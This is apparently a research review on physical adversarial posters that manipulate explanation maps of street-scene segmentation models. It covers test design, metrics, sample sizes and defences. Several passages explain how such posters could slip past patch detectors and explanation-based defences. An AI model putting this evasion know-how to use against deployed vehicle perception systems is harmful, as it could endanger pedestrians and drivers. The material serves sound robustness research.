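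The follow-up, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, shows how misleading a test with a single attack can be. One of its models was a DeepLabv3 trained partly on attacked images to make it resistant. Its mean IoU was 49.6% on unaltered Cityscapes photographs. DAG, the algorithm that Gipiškis used, lowered this to 45.3% with a small step size and 20.8% with a larger one. Another attack lowered it to 0.6%. The model would have seemed very robust if tested only against DAG with the small step size.

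The optimisation itself can also fail, which can make a model look immune to the attack. When Shrestha and colleagues first optimised a decal against UPerNet-Swin-T, a transformer, it succeeded in only 0.5% of cases, about the same as an unoptimised decal. They noticed that the loss had risen instead of falling. After they changed the loss and the way the optimiser represented the pattern, the success rate was 5.9%.

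The ten attacks in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* can each produce a different edit for every image, and the paper keeps the most damaging edit for each image. This is the right way to find a digital worst case, but a printed poster can't be changed for each photograph. The team should therefore choose a single pattern using one set of photographs, then test it unchanged on others.

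### What simulators offer and miss

In a simulator such as CARLA, the team can swap one poster for another while keeping the camera, pedestrian and light exactly the same, and can repeat the scene from hundreds of positions. The simulator supplies the true outline of every object, so nobody has to draw $A$ by hand. It also supplies the exact camera position, which makes it easier to compare maps from different viewpoints.

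Simulated tests omit some real conditions. A standard simulated poster isn't limited to printable colours, and the virtual camera doesn't reproduce a real one's processing. Shrestha and colleagues used renders with no motion blur and only clear weather. Simulated streets also look different enough from real ones that researchers often retrain the segmentation model, as the Pisa group did. Retraining is a particular problem for explanation maps because it changes the weights used to calculate them. A poster that manipulates the retrained model's map may not affect the original model's.

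*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes a compromise between simulation and photography. Yuan and Zhang photograph a real scene from many angles and reconstruct it as a cloud of small coloured blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. They then attach the patch to a surface in the reconstruction and render it from new viewpoints to find what they call its operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions in which the patch works.

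To check the method, researchers printed patches, attached them to seven objects such as a stop sign and a laptop, and took about 305 photographs per scene. They rendered the same views in AdvScene and with an overlay, which warps a flat picture of the patch and pastes it into the image. The table gives the patches' success rates against an image classifier.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Overlay | AdvScene |
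|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

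The overlay's worst error was in close, oblique views, where it predicted 60% success for patches that almost never worked. Testing only in image files can therefore greatly overstate an attack's success. Yuan and Zhang report overall agreement with the photographs of 99.3% for AdvScene and 93.5% for the overlay. These figures overstate both methods' accuracy because overestimates in some rows cancel underestimates in others. Averaged over the eight rows, agreement is 93.7% for AdvScene and 81.0% for the overlay. AdvScene also overestimated success beyond 3 m, which is still a short distance on a street.

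Yuan and Zhang used AdvScene to test patches in 59 scenes built around single objects and 28 driving scenes. Patches that worked in the view used to design them often failed in others. In driving scenes, the range of views in which a patch worked was asymmetric, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. This range also differed between two detectors tested on the same views. A test of the bus-shelter poster should therefore report success by distance and angle for each model, rather than as one average.

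AdvScene doesn't vary lighting, shadows, weather or motion blur, and Yuan and Zhang didn't test segmentation models or explanation maps. Explanation maps may need a more accurate reconstruction than labels do. In the views used to design the patches, the average difference between a render and the photograph was 0.137, or about 35 of 255 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Before relying on such renders, a team should compare the explanation maps for matching renders and photographs of the scene without a patch.

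### Which objects to photograph for comparison

The adversarial poster is one of several conditions in the physical test. All the prints should have the same size, material and position, and come from the same printer.

| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Empty scene | Shows the labels and map before anyone adds an object |
| Blank print | Measures the effect of adding any object of that size |
| Random pattern | Measures the effect of strong colours and contrast |
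| Ordinary output-attack patch | Shows how much the map changes when a patch attacks only the labels |
| Photograph of a person | Shows whether an unoptimised picture works just as well |

If every pixel in the random pattern has its own random colour, the print blurs to an even grey at a distance and becomes a second blank. It is better to cut the adversarial pattern into blocks and rearrange them at random, which preserves its colours and most of its coarse detail. If the rearranged print brightens the map as much as the original does, the effect isn't due to the original arrangement.

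Yuan and Zhang subtract the failure rate in the unpatched scene from the rate with the patch. This corrects for views in which the model fails anyway, but the difference still includes any effect of covering part of the object. Comparing the patch with the blank and random prints separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the object, as the size-matched controls did in the decal study.

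The team should photograph all the conditions from a tripod, in random order, within a few minutes. It should also fix the exposure and white balance, because otherwise a bright poster could make the camera darken the whole picture. A second photograph of the blank print shows how much the explanation map changes when the scene stays the same.

### Comparing maps from different viewpoints

The main comparison should be between prints photographed from the same tripod position, because those photographs need no alignment. The simplest way to compare positions is to outline the poster and the pedestrian in every photograph and measure how much of the explanation map falls inside each outline, so that the maps don't have to match pixel by pixel.

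Comparing the pattern of brightness within the poster does need alignment. Because the poster is flat, a 3 by 3 matrix $H$, called a homography, converts any point on it in one photograph to the same point in another. The team can calculate $H$ from the poster's four corners. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two maps, the aligned version of the second is

$$\tilde h_2(x)=h_2(Hx),$$

and the team then compares $\tilde h_2$ with $h_1$ inside the poster, after scaling both to the same total.

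The same matrix doesn't work for the pedestrian, who stands at a different depth. With a focal length of 711 pixels, moving the camera 1 m sideways shifts a poster 10 m away by 71 pixels and a pedestrian 12 m away by 59. Aligning the poster in the two views would leave the pedestrian misaligned by 12 pixels, which is 40% of a pedestrian's width at that distance.

Markers in the scene can help locate the camera, but they need checking before the session. Shrestha and colleagues reassembled their square marker frame incorrectly, making its width 0.55 times its height, and couldn't use it to recover the camera's position. The known length of the model vehicles gave them a backup, and a poster of known width provides one too.

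### How to measure the change

Four measures are in common use for maps. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two maps $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{2\bar a\,\bar b+c_1}{\bar a^2+\bar b^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2v_{ab}+c_2}{v_a+v_b+c_2}.$$

The first fraction compares the two maps' means, $\bar a$ and $\bar b$. The second uses their variances, $v_a$ and $v_b$, and their covariance, $v_{ab}$. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Software usually calculates the score in small windows and averages the results.

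Spearman's rank correlation ignores the size of the scores and compares their order. If a map has $n$ pixels and $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s ranks in the two maps, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

This formula is exact only if no two pixels in a map have the same score. Grad-CAM sets all negative values to zero, so its maps can contain many ties, which the software has to handle. How negative scores are treated matters for other maps too, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reports rank correlation both with and without absolute values. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses rank correlations for tabular data but SSIM for images, because pixel position matters.

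A very low SSIM or rank correlation may mean only that the map has become noisy. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that random noise gives the lowest expected score on both measures among maps that aren't expected to be negatively related to the original. A high score can also mislead. In *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (2023), a deliberately trivial method called Fake-CAM beat genuine ones on an established measure of stability.

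The third measure is the overlap of the top-scoring pixels. If $T_k(a)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels in map $a$, the overlap is

$$\frac{|T_k(a)\cap T_k(b)|}{k}.$$

The choice of $k$ strongly affects how sensitive the overlap is to an attack. *The Generalizability of Explanations* (2023) uses the top 25% of pixels, which is 230,400 pixels in a 1,280 by 720 image. At 10 m, the pedestrian and the 1.2 m poster together cover only about 11,500 pixels, so even a complete shift from one to the other would hardly affect the overlap. Setting $k$ to roughly the size of the pedestrian would make the measure much more sensitive, but the overlap would still be zero whether the bright area had moved to the poster or to the far side of the street.

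Earth mover's distance measures how far brightness has to move to turn one map into the other, so it takes distance into account. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) compares measures for maps that predict where people look, and finds that only earth mover's distance takes distance into account, but that it ranked the models much as several of the other measures did.

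The fourth measure, the share of the map inside an object, is closest to the attacker's goal, but it favors large objects. At 10 m, the poster covers 1.7 times as many pixels as the pedestrian, so in a uniform map its share would be 1.7 times as large. Dividing each share by the object's area gives an average score per pixel and removes the advantage of size.

A small example shows how much the choice of measure can matter. It divides a map into ten equal regions: one for the pedestrian, one for the poster and eight for the background. The numbers are percentages of the map's total. The last three columns compare each altered map with the original. SSIM is calculated over all ten regions at once, without its constants.

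| Map | Pedestrian | Poster | Background | Rank correlation | Top-region overlap | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 12 | 11, 9, 8, 7, 5, 4, 3, 1 | | | |
| Pedestrian and poster swapped | 12 | 40 | 11, 9, 8, 7, 5, 4, 3, 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Background reversed | 40 | 12 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 11 | −0.02 | 1 | 0.86 |

The swap is what the attacker wants, but the rank correlation is almost perfect because only two neighbouring ranks have changed places. Reversing the ranks in the faint background lowers the correlation to about zero, even though it doesn't change what the map shows as important. A team that used only rank correlation would therefore miss the successful attack and flag the harmless change.

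Dembinsky and colleagues recommend using several complementary measures and comparing the results with random baselines, since few measures have agreed thresholds for a good score. They also warn that a measure may become unreliable once someone has optimised for it. If the attacker's loss includes the poster's share of the map, for instance, the team should also report at least one measure outside the loss.

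They criticize one of the most widely used approaches, which compares maps with regions that people have marked as important. People and models may rely on different evidence, so a correct map of a model that uses the background would get a low score. In the bus shelter example, a poster that is bright in the map can't count as an error just because people think the pedestrian should be bright. The evidence has to come from comparing the prints.

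IoU between the adversarial photograph and the blank-print photograph shows whether the labels stayed the same, but it too depends on the method of averaging. Suppose a pedestrian covers 4,300 pixels in one photograph and 270 in another, and the poster erases the pedestrian's label only in the second. Pooling the pixels from both photographs gives an IoU of 4,300/4,570, or 0.94. Calculating IoU for each photograph and then averaging gives 0.5. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* recommends reporting the per-photograph average as well, because pooled IoU can hide the loss of small objects. In one of its examples, the attacks completely deleted small birds but left much of a large one.

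### How many photographs are enough?

If an attack's true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent captures is $(1-p)^n$. To exclude a rate of $p$ with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, so

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

Ruling out a 5% success rate with 95% confidence requires 59 captures with no successes. Ruling out 12.1%, the simulated rate that Shrestha and colleagues couldn't rule out with 21 pairs, requires 24, and ruling out 1% requires 299.

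These numbers apply only if the attack never succeeds. With one success, the team needs 93 captures to exclude a 5% success rate. A poster that works 2% of the time has a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 59 captures, so a team that expects occasional successes should plan for more than the minimum.

Video frames aren't independent, since consecutive frames show nearly the same view in the same light. If $m$ frames from one drive past the shelter have an average correlation of $r$ in their outcomes, $N$ frames in total are worth about

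$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent ones. With 30 drives of 100 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 frames are worth about 59. The correlation is hard to estimate when nothing succeeds, so the safer course is to count one result per drive.

A single camera position can dominate the average, as it did in the decal study. Across the 21 pairs, the decal lowered the detector's confidence by an average of 0.024. Shrestha and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.001 to 0.067 by resampling the seven camera positions. The interval excludes zero, but without the dominant position the average drop was only 0.003. They rightly treat the result as an anomaly.

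Whether trials count as independent depends on the claim being tested. To test a claim about one bus shelter, the team can return to it at randomly chosen times, with different people and camera positions. To test a claim about bus shelters in general, the team needs many shelters, because repeated visits to one can't measure how results vary between them.

### An example design

The following design tests whether one poster can work in many places. A team could reasonably change the numbers before starting, but not once the test has begun.

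| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Models | SegFormer and PSPNet with full access, DDRNet to test transfer |
| Main explanation | Seg-Grad-CAM for "person" on SegFormer, from one earlier layer |
| Other explanations | Plain gradient and occlusion |
| Scene | A 1.2 m square print on a portable stand, with a volunteer 2 m to one side |
| Distances | 5, 10 and 20 m, at 20 locations each |
| Angles | Facing the poster or 30° to one side, chosen at random |
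| Lighting | Sun, shade and overcast, at 20 locations each |
| Conditions | The adversarial print, the four other prints and the empty scene |
| Captures | 60 locations, six conditions each, plus a repeat of the blank print: 420 photographs |

SegFormer's last layer is unsuitable for Grad-CAM because the resulting map shows little more than the "person" logits. The occlusion maps show whether covering the poster changes the pedestrian's logits. PSPNet is a useful second model because patches have changed its labels far outside the area they cover.

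The team designs the pattern on other photographs, tests it in image files and then in CARLA or a reconstruction, and stops changing it before visiting the 60 locations. The locations should be closed to traffic, such as campus paths and empty car parks, because the output-attack patch could affect the cameras of passing vehicles. Someone covers the poster in each photograph before a colleague outlines the pedestrian, so that the colleague doesn't know which print was there.

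At each location, the team first photographs the blank print and checks whether SegFormer labels the volunteer correctly. If it doesn't, the team moves to a reserve location, because there is no correct labelling for the attack to preserve. The team should also run this check early in the project, because the decal study lost its segmentation results to the same problem.

A location counts as a success for the adversarial print if it meets three conditions:

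- The average map score per pixel is higher on the poster than on the pedestrian.
- With the blank print and with the rearranged pattern, the score is higher on the pedestrian.
- Compared with the blank-print photograph, IoU for the pedestrian is at least 0.85, and no more than 1% of the pixels outside the poster have a different label.

An IoU threshold of 0.9 would be too strict. At 20 m, the pedestrian is only about 18 pixels wide in the 711-pixel camera image, so a sideways shift of one pixel would lower IoU to 0.89.

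If the attack fails at all 60 locations, the team can exclude a success rate of 5% for this poster, model and explanation method. It can't exclude 5% for each distance, because failing at all 20 locations at one distance is still consistent with a success rate of up to 13.9%.

To claim that the attack works, the team also counts the locations where the rearranged pattern meets the same conditions and the adversarial print doesn't. If the two prints were equally effective, each would be equally likely to win at any location where only one succeeds. Five wins for the adversarial print and no losses would then have a probability of 1 in 32 (about 3%), low enough to support the claim. If the rearranged pattern won once, the adversarial print would need seven wins. Results in between are inconclusive. With two successes, for instance, the true success rate could still be as high as 10%.

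The comparisons with the output-attack patch and the photograph of a person test different things. If the photograph meets the rule as often as the adversarial print, the map is easy to manipulate, but optimising the print has added nothing. The results for the other models and explanation methods are secondary, but the team should publish all of them.

### Are readers misled?

A poster that changes the map might not fool an engineer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* cautions that measuring human visual perception is an open research problem, and Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that automatic scores can't replace tests with people. They also warn that a system's developers are prone to confirmation bias, so the maps should be shown to engineers from outside the team.

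The team could recruit 120 engineers and divide them at random into three groups. Each engineer would see ten of the 60 locations, chosen at random. The first group would see the photographs, labels and maps for the adversarial print, and the second would see those for the rearranged pattern. The third would see the adversarial photographs and labels without maps, because a garish poster alone might make people suspicious.

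For each scene, the team asks readers, "If a plain poster hung here instead, would the model still label this person correctly?" The correct answer, taken from the blank-print photograph, is yes at every location because of the initial check. The team therefore mixes in ten other scenes where replacing an object does change the label, so that readers can't score well by always answering yes.

The analysis scores each reader by their share of wrong answers about the ten test locations. If each reader judged only one location, about 39 readers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong answers from 20% to 50%. Having each reader judge ten locations makes the test more sensitive. If the first group makes clearly more mistakes than both other groups, the manipulated maps have misled people. If all three groups do equally well, the poster has changed the map without misleading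 readers.

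## Can explanation maps be protected against physical attacks?

A protection can either make the explanation map harder to change or detect the object changing it. Researchers have tested several protections of each kind, but apparently only one, a detector by Rossolini and colleagues, on both a segmentation model and a printed object. That detector was designed to find patches that change labels. No one seems to have tested any protection against a printed object designed to change an explanation map.

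### Smoother networks and averaged maps

Dombrowski and colleagues' curvature bound implies that replacing ReLU with softplus should make explanation maps more stable. Rieger and Hansen object that this defeats the purpose of the explanation, because it would come from a different network than the predictions.

This objection doesn't apply if developers train and deploy a smoother network from the start. Baniecki and Biecek describe several ways to do so, such as adding to the training loss a penalty on the Hessian or on differences between the maps of nearby images. One such method also made models more resistant to output attacks.

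Averaging can be applied to a model that is already trained. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for noisy copies of the image, takes many times as much computation as a single map. *Is your explanation stable?* proposes MeTFA, which tests whether each pixel's median score over the noisy copies is above or below a threshold. The paper applies MeTFA to the grid saliency maps of segmentation models to find cases where the models rely on context. It also uses MeTFA to defend against explanation attacks, but in a separate application. Of the 21 defences in Baniecki and Biecek's table, only MeTFA is listed with a dataset of street scenes.

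Smoothing and averaging help most against faint edits. In the two-pixel model, either method kept the faint edit from moving more than about 6% of the map. But if a bold poster raises $x_2$ to 1.11 while $x_1$ stays at 1.01, the pedestrian's share falls to 27% with softplus and 24% with averaging, at the same settings as before. If $x_2$ rises to 3, the share is nearly zero with either method. Good protection shouldn't prevent this last shift, because the logit then depends mainly on the poster.

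### Combining explanation methods

Rieger and Hansen scale the maps from several explanation methods to the same total and average them. Let $E_1,\dots,E_J$ be the maps, $\bar E$ their average and $\hat E$ a hypothetical true map. Then

$$\frac1J\sum_j\|E_j-\hat E\|^2=\|\bar E-\hat E\|^2+\frac1J\sum_j\|E_j-\bar E\|^2.$$

The last term can't be negative, so the error of the average map is never larger than the average error of the separate maps. However, this doesn't limit how far an attacker can move the average. If an attack moves every map in the same way, averaging gives no protection.

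They therefore tested the average against an attacker who knew the network, the explanation methods and how the defence combined them. The attack altered 100 ImageNet photographs to make VGG-16's maps match those of other photographs. The table shows how much closer each map came to its target, so lower values in the middle columns are better for the defender.

| Map | Rise in correlation with target | Rise in overlap of top 10% of pixels | Mean squared change to image |
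|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 |

The average was the hardest map to manipulate, but a rise of 0.54 in correlation is still a large change. The attack on the average also altered the images less than half as much as any other attack. Rieger and Hansen take this as further evidence of robustness, but the attack may have stopped too early. An attacker willing to make larger changes, such as a poster designer, might have had more success. The tests did not include Grad-CAM, segmentation models or printed objects.

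### What a certified explanation guarantees

A defence that resists one attack may fail against a better one. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, instead offer a guarantee against every possible change to the image up to a stated size. They treat the explanation map as a segmentation with two classes, important and unimportant, and certify pixels as follows:

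1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image 100 times, and compute a map for each copy.
2. In each map, mark the top $K$% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. Certify a pixel if the probability that it gets the same mark in a noisy copy is above a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise, abstain.

The certified marks then hold for every change $\delta$ to the image that satisfies

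$$\|\delta\|_2<R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

Here $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The guarantee works because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new distributions overlap so much that a mark with a probability above $\tau$ must keep its majority.

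With the default settings, $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$, the radius $R$ is 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10. Anani and colleagues also tested radii of 0.17 and 0.22. The certificates hold with 99.9% confidence because each probability is estimated from 100 noisy copies. They apply only to the majority result over those copies, so an ordinary map has no guarantee.

The team tested 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 photographs. When they computed maps at the input layer, RISE and LRP had the most certified pixels, while the plain gradient and integrated gradients had almost none. Maps from the final layer were generally more stable. Grad-CAM and similar methods did well at the final layer on convolutional networks but poorly on the transformer.

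A stable map can still be uninformative. Anani and colleagues put four photographs of different classes in a grid and measured how many of the pixels certified as important were in the correct photograph. RISE, occlusion and LRP were almost perfect with $K=10$, as was Grad-CAM at the final layer. The plain gradient had many certified pixels at the final layer of convolutional networks, but its map was a nearly constant grid pattern that located the correct photograph no better than chance.

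The certificates also take a lot of computation. RISE used 6,000 masks for each map, so 100 noisy copies require 600,000 runs of the model per photograph. Stricter thresholds need more copies. With 100 copies, the method certified no pixels at $\tau=0.95$, because the 99.9% lower bound on the probability is 0.933 even if all the copies agree.

### Why the guarantee doesn't cover a poster

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.10 covers a uniform change of only 0.07 grey levels across a 224 by 224 colour photograph. Even the faint edits that Gipiškis made to image files were larger, with mean squared errors that correspond to a $\|\delta\|_2$ of about 0.47 for the peaches and 1.5 for the drone images. Edits outside the radius may fail, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that they will.

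A poster changes fewer pixels, but much more strongly. At 10 m, the 1.2 m poster would be about 15 pixels wide in a photograph of that size. If its pattern differs from a plain poster by 50 grey levels in every colour, then

$$\|\delta\|_2=\frac{50}{255}\sqrt{15\times15\times3}\approx5.1,$$

which is 51 times the default radius. To stay within the radius, the pattern could differ from the plain poster by only about one grey level. Adding more noise wouldn't solve the problem. With $\tau=0.75$, a radius of 5.1 needs noise with a standard deviation of 7.6, when the whole range from black to white is 1.

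To be useful against posters, a certificate would have to cover any change within a region of limited size. Such guarantees exist for predictions. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) describes DetectorGuard, which compares an object detector's output with that of a classifier whose features each depend on only a small part of the image, so a patch can affect only a few of them. This approach may not suit segmentation models, which often use distant context to label a pixel.

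### Detecting unusually strong activations

Rossolini and colleagues designed their detector specifically for segmentation models. It uses the fact that adversarial patches often cause unusually strong activations inside the network. At each position $u$ in one layer, the detector finds the largest absolute activation over all the feature maps $F^k$ and computes

$$z_u=\frac{\max_k|F^k_u|-m}{s},\qquad \text{score}=\sum_{u:\,z_u>\theta} z_u.$$

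The mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ come from 1,000 photographs without patches, and only 0.1% of the values from those photographs exceed $\theta$. If the score is above a second threshold, the detector reports a patch.

On BiSeNet, the detector's scores for patched and clean Cityscapes photographs did not overlap, so a suitable threshold could catch every patch without a false alarm. The detector added little to the model's running time, whereas HyperNeuron, the earlier method it is based on, added 20% on ICNet and 50% on BiSeNet.

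The team also tested patches designed by an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to cause label errors while keeping activations low. With a threshold chosen for a strong patch against ICNet, the detector reliably caught only patches whose optimisation gave at least 80% of the weight to label errors. It raised no false alarms. Patches designed mainly to evade detection did little more damage than random patterns.

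This trade-off is less reassuring for explanation maps, because an explanation attack isn't supposed to change labels. A poster probably needs strong activations to look bright in a Grad-CAM map, and the detector might flag those. A poster designed to stay dark doesn't need them, so the detector could easily miss it.

The printed poster in Pisa produced weaker activations than patches in image files. Rossolini and colleagues therefore suggest lowering the threshold so that it would flag 1% of clean calibration photographs. The detector flagged two frames taken close to the poster, but missed earlier ones, including a frame in which the poster had affected several areas. When the team covered the poster in white, the scores for the two flagged frames fell below the threshold. This is good evidence that the poster triggered the detector, but a few frames of one poster aren't enough to establish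 a detection rate. At 30 frames per second, a 1% false alarm rate would mean 18 false alarms a minute.

### Using explanation maps to find patches

Other detectors use explanation maps to find the patch. An early example, *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha et al., 2019), masked the pixels with the highest integrated gradients scores and checked whether the classifier's label changed. The paper tested this by pasting three different patches into ImageNet photographs. Masking 0.4% of the pixels changed the label in 98% to 99.7% of photographs where a patch had fooled the classifier, but also in 33% of photographs without a patch, which is far too many false alarms for practical use.

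Mu's defence for object detectors in cars compares the detector's current output with its output half a second earlier. It computes an explanation map only if the difference is large enough to suggest an attack. The map, made with guided backpropagation, scores how much each pixel contributed to the difference. The defence then masks the regions with unusually high scores and runs the detector again.

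Mu tested this on 100 driving videos, with and without patches added to the files. The defence flagged 95% of frames with large patches but only 52% of those with small ones. The reported accuracy and precision imply that it also flagged roughly a fifth of frames without a patch. Many of these false alarms may have done little harm, because the masking step often finds nothing suspicious. The defence lowered mean average precision only from 0.46 to 0.44 on clean videos and raised it from 0.22 to 0.36 on attacked ones.

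The detector processed 63 frames per second without the defence. With the defence, it processed 56 on clean videos and 20 under attack, below the videos' recording rate of 30.

The test patches appeared suddenly at a random moment, whereas a real poster gradually takes up more of the image as the car approaches. The defence would probably miss the poster in many of the early frames, when it looks small, and store the outputs for those frames as clean references. This could make the poster harder to detect later.

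### When the detector depends on the map

If an attacker can manipulate explanation maps, a detector that relies on them may fail. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that both the model and its maps are open to attack, but argue that an attacker would have to defeat both at once, which the attacks they tested did not do. Subramanya and colleagues had already designed patches that changed a classifier's label but were not highlighted in its Grad-CAM map. Those patches might not fool integrated gradients, but they show that an attacker can fool a model and its explanation map at once in image files.

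Neither Jha and colleagues nor Mu tested patches designed to evade their own defence. Mu's defence would be hard to evade, because the attacker would have to hide objects from the detector while keeping the patch dark in the map of the change between frames. But Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated guided backpropagation maps on classifiers, so the maps used in the defence may not be accurate under attack.

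An explanation attack could avoid Mu's defence without manipulating that map. The defence computes a map only after the model's output changes, and the bus-shelter poster is designed to leave the output almost the same. Comparing explanation maps between frames might reveal the poster, but it would also cause false alarms, because maps change as the camera moves.

An engineer reviewing a recording has time to check a suspicious map by occlusion, which doesn't use gradients. If covering the poster hardly changes the pedestrian's logits, the map has exaggerated the poster's influence. If the logits fall sharply, the map correctly shows that the poster matters in this scene, but an ordinary poster might have had the same effect.
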